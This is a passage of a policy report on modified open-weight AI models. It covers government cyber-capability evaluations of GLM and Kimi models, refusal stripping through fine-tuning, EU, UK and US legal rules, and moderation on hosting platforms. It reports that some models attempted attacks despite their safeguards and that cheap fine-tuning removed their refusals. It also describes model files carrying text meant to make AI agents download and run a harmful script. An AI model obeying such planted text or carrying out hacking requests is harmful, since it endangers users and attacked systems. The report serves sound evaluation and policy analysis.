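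The interval was even shorter for GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment of that model on 17 July 2026, and four weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 were still correct, but they no longer indicated what someone with enough money and practice tasks could build from the base model.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the tools or the mode of release. Developers know about these changes because they make them. But a new technique in someone else's paper can make a model more dangerous even if its developer has not touched it for a year. A developer who tests the model again at that point can still warn defenders and use the results to inform the decision about the next model.

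### What governments test, and when

Government institutes also test open-weight models, usually after anyone can download them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers tried publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks without any stated bad purpose. CAISI called its findings on safeguards a lower bound, because it had tried to misuse the model only by rewording requests and had not tested a version with the refusals removed.

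The UK AI Security Institute measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. It treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed systems before attackers get something similar without the safeguards.

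That time may be shorter than estimated. The institute says it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and an attacker may well make that effort. It also cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

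One government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out before the model's weights. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The assessment appeared on 23 July. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

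The two institutes called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. A more basic problem is that testers who can reach a model only through a hosted service cannot edit its weights, so they cannot find out what an attacker could do by editing them. Testers who wait for the weights to be released can try everything, but by then attackers will have the weights too. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal states, which would solve the problem if developers granted it before release.

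The official results for GLM-5.3 came later. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

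| Model | Who tested it | Weights published (2026) | Assessment published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June | 17 July |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AI Security Institute | 16 June | 17 July |
| Kimi K3 | UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Planned by 27 July | 23 July |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Late August | 17 September |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Late August | 30 October |

None of these institutes could have stopped a release, because they test models but have no regulatory powers, and both developers are Chinese companies. If the Kimi K3 results had been alarming, the British and American testers could have published them, warned defenders and tried to persuade Moonshot to wait. In August 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

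### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai therefore chose on its own to hold GLM-5.3 back. On 14 August the company announced the model and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners would examine the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards.

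Z.ai had already worked with outsiders before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Their trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. These testers were not necessarily the partners who had access during the delay. Such trials help defenders and show what the model can do as released, but they don't show how much more dangerous others could make it. Z.ai's model card lists capability scores but no results for a version that the company had stripped of its refusals or trained for harm.

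Z.ai delayed little besides the release of the large model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company opened the model to paying customers, with subscriptions from $18 a month, before it published the weights. While those weights were still unavailable, Z.ai also revealed that a popular anonymous model called Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, and published Flash's weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Flash, which later built the Chrome attack in Anthropic's tests, has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as the large model.

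Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai still published the weights on schedule. It had acknowledged from the start that it could not control how people changed or used them after release. A stored copy of the model's Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

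Software makers had two weeks to repair the flaws that Z.ai's partners had reported, which is a short time to repair thousands of flaws. Z.ai had the same two weeks to find faults it could still correct. Anthropic later spent a few thousand dollars to remove nearly all of the refusals that Z.ai had strengthened.

Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present this release as a practical example of the staged approach in their framework, which appeared afterwards. The framework sorts models into three zones:

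| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with additional measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

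Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because publication removes the margin of safety that comes from monitoring and blocking users. If a closed model crosses a threshold at capability c, an open one should cross it at c − m, where m is the lost margin. The framework does not specify a value for m. Developers are supposed to weigh what the model can do, how people will use it and who might misuse it against society's ability to absorb the harm.

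The framework leaves a good deal to the developer's judgment. It calls for the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed ones, and for standard tests when it is level with them. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was less than one percentage point ahead of the best closed model at finding known flaws but almost 24 points behind at building attacks, so the level of scrutiny it deserved depends on which test is used.

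The yellow zone is also difficult to apply to a release that ends with a public download. Vetting the first users reduces risk only while they are the only users. Once anyone can download the weights, the relevant condition is the green zone's, which requires the risk to be acceptable even for a maliciously modified version. Under the framework, testing such versions is a necessary step before an open-weight release. For GLM-5.3, the public evidence from such tests came from Anthropic, a competitor, a month after the weights were released.

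### When the test itself is a crime

Developers of image models cannot simply copy OpenAI's method to check for CSAM. Making such images is a crime in the UK, even with AI, so a tester who asks a model for one to see whether it refuses may commit the offence if the model complies. IWF (2025) warned that testers risked breaking the law even if they created criminal imagery inadvertently. A malicious fine-tuning test would be legally riskier, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to adapt or possess a CSA image-generator.

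*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) says that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a correction has worked. The British government's remedy is a "technology testing defence". The bill originally allowed ministers to authorise tests only for investigating generators of child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider power that would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent, and other aids to child abuse, such as advice on grooming.

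The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that set out a defence to particular offences. The Secretary of State then authorises particular testers, who can rely on the defence if they keep to the conditions. A minister promised the House of Lords that the conditions would be "rigorous", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government has said that it wants the testers to include AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF.

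The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. The defence for testers also requires regulations and an authorisation, so the Act's passage alone did not protect them. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a power to let "relevant organisations" possess image-generators for purposes such as testing, but does not name any of these organisations. It is unclear whether ministers have since made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until they do, a developer or charity that runs such tests takes a legal risk.

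If the regulations permit only possession of an image-generator, a charity could examine modified models that offenders already share. A developer running a malicious fine-tuning test would also need a defence for adapting a model and for any illegal images it made or used during the test.

Testing would still be voluntary under the UK plan. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC, who welcomed the plan but said that "this cannot be optional". A mandatory test could show before release whether a model produces abuse images too readily, but not what later adapters would add.

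## Who is responsible under AI regulation once a model has been modified?

Developers cannot test a modification that does not exist yet, so lawmakers have to decide whether the original developer, the person who made the change, or nobody is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules now in force, and it treats models and systems separately. A model is roughly the weights, while a system is a working product built around them, such as an app that alters photographs.

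The Act has one set of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and other rules for AI systems. Someone who modifies an open-weight model may fall under either or neither, depending on how much they change the model, what they build with the result and whether they share it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

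Such changes are hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as an indicator. If C is the number of calculations that went into the original model and M the number that went into the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

M > C / 3

Many developers do not publish C. If a modifier cannot find or estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model counts as having systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

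Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. At six calculations per weight per token, this takes

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about 800,000 times below the higher threshold and 8,000 times below the lower one. The calculation is simpler if the modifier knows how much text the developer used. Six times the number of weights appears on both sides and cancels out, so someone who retrains the whole model exceeds the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need more than about five trillion, half a million times as many as in the example.

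The harmful modifications described earlier come out as follows:

| Modification | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Times below the lower threshold | Times below the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a deepfake adapter on one person's photographs | 4.5 × 10^16 | 740,000 | 74 million |
| Teaching a filtered model of 6.9 billion weights about biological weapons | 1.2 × 10^19 | 2,700 | 270,000 |
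| Stripping the refusals from GLM-5.3 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 10 | 1,000 |

The estimate for the adapter assumes a gaming card that performs 50 trillion calculations a second for 15 minutes. The GLM-5.3 estimate is deliberately high because it counts all of Anthropic's 2,200 processor-hours as training at 400 trillion calculations a second. Even so, none of the three estimates is close to the threshold that would apply to a large model.

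A compute test measures how much training someone did, regardless of what the model learned. A hospital that spends months adapting a model to medical records could exceed the threshold, while someone who trains a model to make fake nude images of a colleague will not. The underlying standard is broader than the compute test. Removing the refusals from a model that can build cyberattacks plausibly changes its systemic risk a great deal, and on that reading the person who removes them should count as a provider, however little compute they used. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could accept that argument. But the European Commission says in its published answers on the guidelines that it will base its enforcement on them, and that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

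The Commission set the threshold high to support innovation, so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. There is also a practical argument for basing the threshold on compute. Anyone can estimate compute before training starts, but finding out whether a modified model has become dangerous takes specialist tests that a student or a small firm could not run. If everyone who fine-tuned a model took on a provider's duties, many people with harmless projects would either ignore the law or stop publishing.

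A lower threshold would achieve less than it might seem to. The Commission requires modifiers who cross the threshold to document only the modification itself, including any new training data. Someone who trained a model to produce abuse images would be very unlikely to document that accurately. These duties also begin only when someone places a model on the EU market, so a modifier who keeps the model to themselves has no duties under the model rules, however much computing they used.

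The Act contains a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and this test does not depend on compute. A person who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or who changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes over as its provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the earlier provider to help the new one with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Lawmakers could therefore tie responsibility to purpose when they wanted to. But the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment, credit and policing, does not include writing attack code.

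### What the original provider still owes

A company that publishes an open-weight model remains the model's provider after others modify it. The company's obligations depend on whether the model counts as having systemic risk.

The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these duties, except for the copyright policy and the summary, as long as they let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without charge and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. The two remaining duties have little to do with what a modifier might add, although an outsider may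 be able to tell from the summary which kinds of data the developer left out.

Some of the image models that people modify most may not even reach this level. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as the usual sign of a general-purpose model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reported about 150,000 processor-hours of training. At a realistic 100 trillion calculations a second, that comes to 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly half the guidelines' figure. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, so a smaller model can qualify if it is general enough. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

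Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, and releasing a model openly does not exempt them. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, although this protection achieves little once the developer has published the weights.

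A strong open-weight model can fall below 10^25 FLOP. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights enter the estimate. A hypothetical model with 750 billion weights that uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The presumption would not apply to the model, whatever its capabilities. The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the Commission would first have to notice those capabilities, and by then others might already have the weights.

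The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, deals more directly with modification by others. Its safety and security chapter lists how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards as a source of systemic risk. Signatories commit to choosing safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to taking into account how they release the model. When the risk includes misuse, their evaluations should match what realistic attackers could get the model to do. For an open-weight release, this comes close to requiring a malicious fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

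Taken literally, the standard for safeguards could be very demanding, because fine-tuning easily undoes trained refusals. A developer of a dangerous model would then have to rely on filtering the training data, staging the release or withholding the weights. On a more lenient reading, "robust enough" means as robust as current methods allow. Signing the code of practice is also optional. Meta declined in July 2025, and the first list of signatories, published that August, included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

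The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository for download. The Act therefore covers, at least in principle, a Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

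### Whose conduct the nudification ban covers

The rules on AI systems more directly address the image abuse that modified models make possible. On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on systems that produce CSAM. The ban applies regardless of how much compute was used, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

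Users of X prompted calls for a ban by getting its chatbot Grok to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Grok runs on its owner's servers, but the Digital Omnibus also has to work for downloadable models, which its wording fits less well.

Anyone who places a system on the market or puts it into service breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. This clearly covers someone who trains an open-weight image model to undress people and offers it as a finished app. The ban applies to the model's original developer, who did not intend that use, only if the prohibited output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

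Responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant" modification. Training a deepfake adapter is a trivial change if judged by effort, but it may be a substantial technical change because the model can then generate a likeness that it couldn't before. Loading an adapter that somebody else has published takes even less effort.

If adapters do not count as significant modifications, almost any capable open image model could fall under the ban unless its developer had adequate safeguards, and no safeguard on a private computer is reliable. If they do count, the developer escapes responsibility for the method used to make tens of thousands of deepfake variants. The European Union's explanatory text in the Digital Omnibus gives open developers some leeway under either reading. Safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system. When people circumvent them, the corrections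 expected of a provider depend on how it released the system, and the text gives open-source release as its example. The possible measures it lists include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which a developer can do before release.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. The ban allows systems that make intimate images of consenting people, but the provider of a system intended for that purpose should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. A website can ask the person depicted to confirm their identity, but a downloaded model cannot enforce such a check because the user can remove it.

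In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but argued that lawmakers had to design it carefully so that it would not catch legitimate uses. The ban in the final text does not cover cartoons, nudes that depict no identifiable person, or edits that do not make an image more explicit. For CSAM, the text also takes account of the testing problem that British developers face. A tester may use a system to assess whether it complies if national law offers a suitable defence, so whether testing is allowed may differ between member states.

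### Does the ban reach private modification?

The man in the earlier example trained an adapter at home on photographs of a former colleague. If he keeps the adapter and the images to himself, the ban on use probably does not apply to him.

The new rule prohibits use only where a "deployer" uses a system to make the banned material. The Act's definition of a deployer, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II* reproduces, excludes anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A photographer who makes fake nudes for a client is therefore a deployer, but a man who makes them for his own gratification is not.

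Public accounts of the ban tend to omit this step. The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, issued the day the ban took effect, states without qualification that nobody may use such systems in the EU. Euronews (2026) also listed users among those the ban would affect, but it reported that the main burden would shift to companies and quoted Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". Alexandersson (2026) went further in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, published on the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, and wrote that making such images on a home computer directly breaks the EU law. That claim is hard to reconcile with the definition of a deployer, and Alexandersson also accepts that national criminal law will usually deal with private individuals.

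Two arguments support a wider reading. The first is that making sexual images of somebody else against their will is not a purely personal matter, especially where it is a crime. The second is that the Commission has already read private use narrowly in a related area. According to Conventus Law, its draft guidelines on labelling AI-made content say that a person who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy decisions cannot rely on the exception. But that person published the deepfake, whereas the man in this example has shown his images to nobody.

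The other argument treats him as a provider. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. He combined a base model, an adapter and some software into a tool for undressing his colleague, so he has arguably built a system and put it into service for himself. The exception for personal activity protects deployers but does not mention providers. But the Act defines a provider as someone who markets a system or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, which is an odd way to describe someone who made a tool for private use. The ban is only days old, and no court has ruled on the point. The more natural reading is that product regulation does not cover him, but the argument from own use is not frivolous.

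His position changes when he puts the adapter online, but it is not entirely clear how. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing, and a hobbyist who gives away a file may not be engaged in commercial activity. An adapter is also only part of a system. Alexandersson writes that distributing weights is not obviously covered, but also that uploading an adapter made for undressing people is illegal. Because placing on the market refers to the first time someone makes a product available, it is also unclear how the ban treats an adapter that its maker uploaded in 2024 and that others still download.

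The Commission could settle some of these questions. On 2 December it published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Like its guidelines on models, they will show how it intends to enforce the law but will not bind the courts.

### Who would enforce it

Responsibility for enforcement depends on who built the AI system and the model underneath it. The EU's AI Office has sole responsibility when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a nudification app that an unrelated developer builds on a published model. Modified versions of open-weight models are therefore mainly the responsibility of authorities in the 27 member states, while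 the AI Office oversees the companies that made the original models.

In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times. An app's operator could move to a country with weak enforcement, but users elsewhere in the EU could still complain to their own authorities.

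Offenders can be fined up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. A large company has reason to fear such a fine, but an anonymous uploader may have no assets or known address. On the first day the Commission also used its separate powers under the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps, though none of the four is mainly a site for sharing models.

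INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that receive reports of abuse material, also points out in its explainer *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that banning a system does not remove images already in circulation.

### How California and New York count fine-tuning

The two US state laws on the most advanced AI cover catastrophes and have no equivalent of the EU's nudification ban for model developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

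| Law | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | How later fine-tuning counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (model rules) | In force | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | A modifier becomes a provider above a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP | Adds later training to the model's total |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Close to California's approach |
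| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Original developer kept duties for models modified with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP |

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

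An outsider who fine-tunes somebody else's model may have no duties under SB 53. The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing of their own to meet the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The fine-tuner who trained on 10 million tokens used 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 24 million times too little. If the base model was above the threshold, the modified version may still count as a frontier model, because its total includes the original training. In that case, nobody would have a duty to assess the modified version, even though the law would cover it.

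The original developer's duties apply mostly before and at release. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of its own model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They could describe in that framework how they test for malicious fine-tuning, but SB 53 does not prescribe such a test.

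Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One category is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. An open licence authorises modification in advance, so this category fits open-weight models poorly. A catastrophe caused with a modified model could still fall under another category, but the developer could report it only if it learned that its model was involved.

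The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. But it placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small outside team would have had no duties under it. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's definitions close to California's, so it probably doesn't cover an outsider who fine-tunes a published model either. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California.

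The thresholds also leave out many original developers. The hypothetical model with 40 billion active weights took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fourteenth of either state's threshold. A company could publish a model of that kind with considerable hacking ability and have no obligations under either law. The image models behind most deepfakes are far smaller.

### The bill that kept the original developer responsible

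California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that explicitly addressed modifications by other people, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" as an unmodified copy of such a model, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

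Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned model would have become a new covered model, with the person who trained it as its developer, if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold was 30 per cent of the minimum for an original model, which is close to the EU's. In the EU, a modification below the threshold creates no new provider, and the original provider owes specific duties about misuse only if its model has systemic risk. SB 1047 would have kept every such modification of a covered model within the original developer's duty of care. The fine-tuner with 10 million tokens used about one seven-millionth of the threshold compute, so the original developer would have had to consider that change before publishing the weights.

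Supporters could argue that the developer was the right party to hold responsible, because it chooses whether to publish, has the money to test and knows that people will remove the model's refusals. Critics of the bill, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned that developers would stop sharing models if they had to answer for what strangers did with them. The bill made some allowance for this. Its shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and it imposed a duty of reasonable care, which does not make a developer liable for every harm that follows. Even so, a cautious company might well have decided it was safest to keep its weights private.

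In his veto message, Newsom objected to using size and cost to decide which models the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That criticism applies especially to fine-tuning, a cheap way to produce small, specialised models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and dropped the original developer's duty of care for other people's derivatives.

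## What can model-hosting platforms find and remove?

Nobody can watch people modify models at home, so a hosting platform often gets the first chance to stop a harmful modification, when its maker uploads the file. The platform will stop it only if its staff recognise what the file is for and the platform's rules forbid it.

### What the platform can see

A hosting platform has the model file and whatever the uploader chooses to add, such as a name, a description, tags and sample images. It also records which account uploaded the file and how often people download it. Some platforms also run models on their own servers so that visitors can try them in a web browser. Hugging Face calls these demonstrations Spaces and could in principle inspect the requests and results there. It cannot inspect what happens on the maker's computer before upload or on a user's computer after download.

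It is hard to judge a model by examining its file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories (uploaders' file folders) on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, explained that two contained a Windows trojan and the other three contained text meant to make AI agents fetch and run a harmful script. At least four of the five had names that advertised an "uncensored" or "abliterated" model, so people who look for models stripped of safeguards can become victims.

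A scanner can recognise these attacks because they consist of code or text that does not belong in a model file. A harmful capability is stored in the weights themselves, and a scanner can't easily tell the weights of a deepfake adapter from those of an adapter for drawing cows. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company works with a security firm, Protect AI, to scan models for malicious code. These scans protect people who download a model, but not people whose faces the model can reproduce.

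Platforms can also look for copies of files they have already removed by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. Identical files have identical hashes. By late November Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories, but Cornelißen used a hash to show that one of the files was still available on another site, Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads. The method works only for exact copies, because compressing a model or training it even slightly further changes the hash. 10a Labs found that other accounts often repackage models whose safeguards have been removed.

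To find out what an unfamiliar model can do, a platform has to run it and try some requests. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026) and nearly 3.3 million by late November, an increase of roughly 2,500 a day. Staff could not test that many by hand. Automated testing could flag more harmless models than harmful ones, because harmful models make up a small share of the total. Suppose that 10,000 of the 3.27 million models broke the rules, and that a test caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 harmful models and about 32,600 harmless ones, so almost four in five alarms would be false.

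Moderators therefore rely heavily on labels and user complaints. Researchers rely on labels too. Hawkins and colleagues identified deepfake variants from the names, descriptions, tags and other information that accompanied the models. They would probably have missed a variant with a neutral name and no sample images, and a moderator might miss it too.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code or is "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. The company can remove files, disable access to them, and suspend or close accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it also reserves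 the right to moderate other material if developments in AI create new risks.

One clause comes close to addressing modified models. It requires users, before uploading anything, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use the upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It therefore covers what a model could do as well as its intended purpose. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone.

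The other rules fit models less well because they are written largely for content. Moderators can see whether a photograph shows a naked person, but the same image model can produce a landscape for one user and a fake nude for the next. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) acknowledged that models pose new moderation problems that static content does not, and made consent a core value of the policy. Still, an adapter trained on a woman's face is not itself a sexual image. The ban clearly covers explicit samples on the adapter's page, but it covers the adapter only if moderators consider its likely purpose.

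GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deals with this more directly by barring projects that are designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage or promote doing so in any way. Its moderators consider context when they apply the rule, including how a project is configured and marketed. They can therefore catch an adapter whose file looks harmless if its description is suggestive, but they still miss adapters whose descriptions look harmless too.

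Hugging Face depends on users to report many of the problems on its platform. According to its *Moderation* instructions, reporting a repository opens a public discussion on it. This suits a dispute about a broken model, but someone who finds an adapter that generates her face would draw attention to it by complaining there. The company also accepts private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff account, no-mad, told the owners of a Space that a private report had led the company to offending pictures in its gallery. The staff member had flagged the Space and offered to reinstate it if the owners removed the pictures or added guardrails.

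Staff can also put a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag on a repository. Visitors then see a warning before they reach the page, but they can still click through and download the model. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the tag is meant to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for.

Hugging Face has sometimes applied its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company deleted models that could imitate the Chinese president's singing, partly on the grounds that they impersonated him without consent, but kept models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden.

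### Models that no longer refuse

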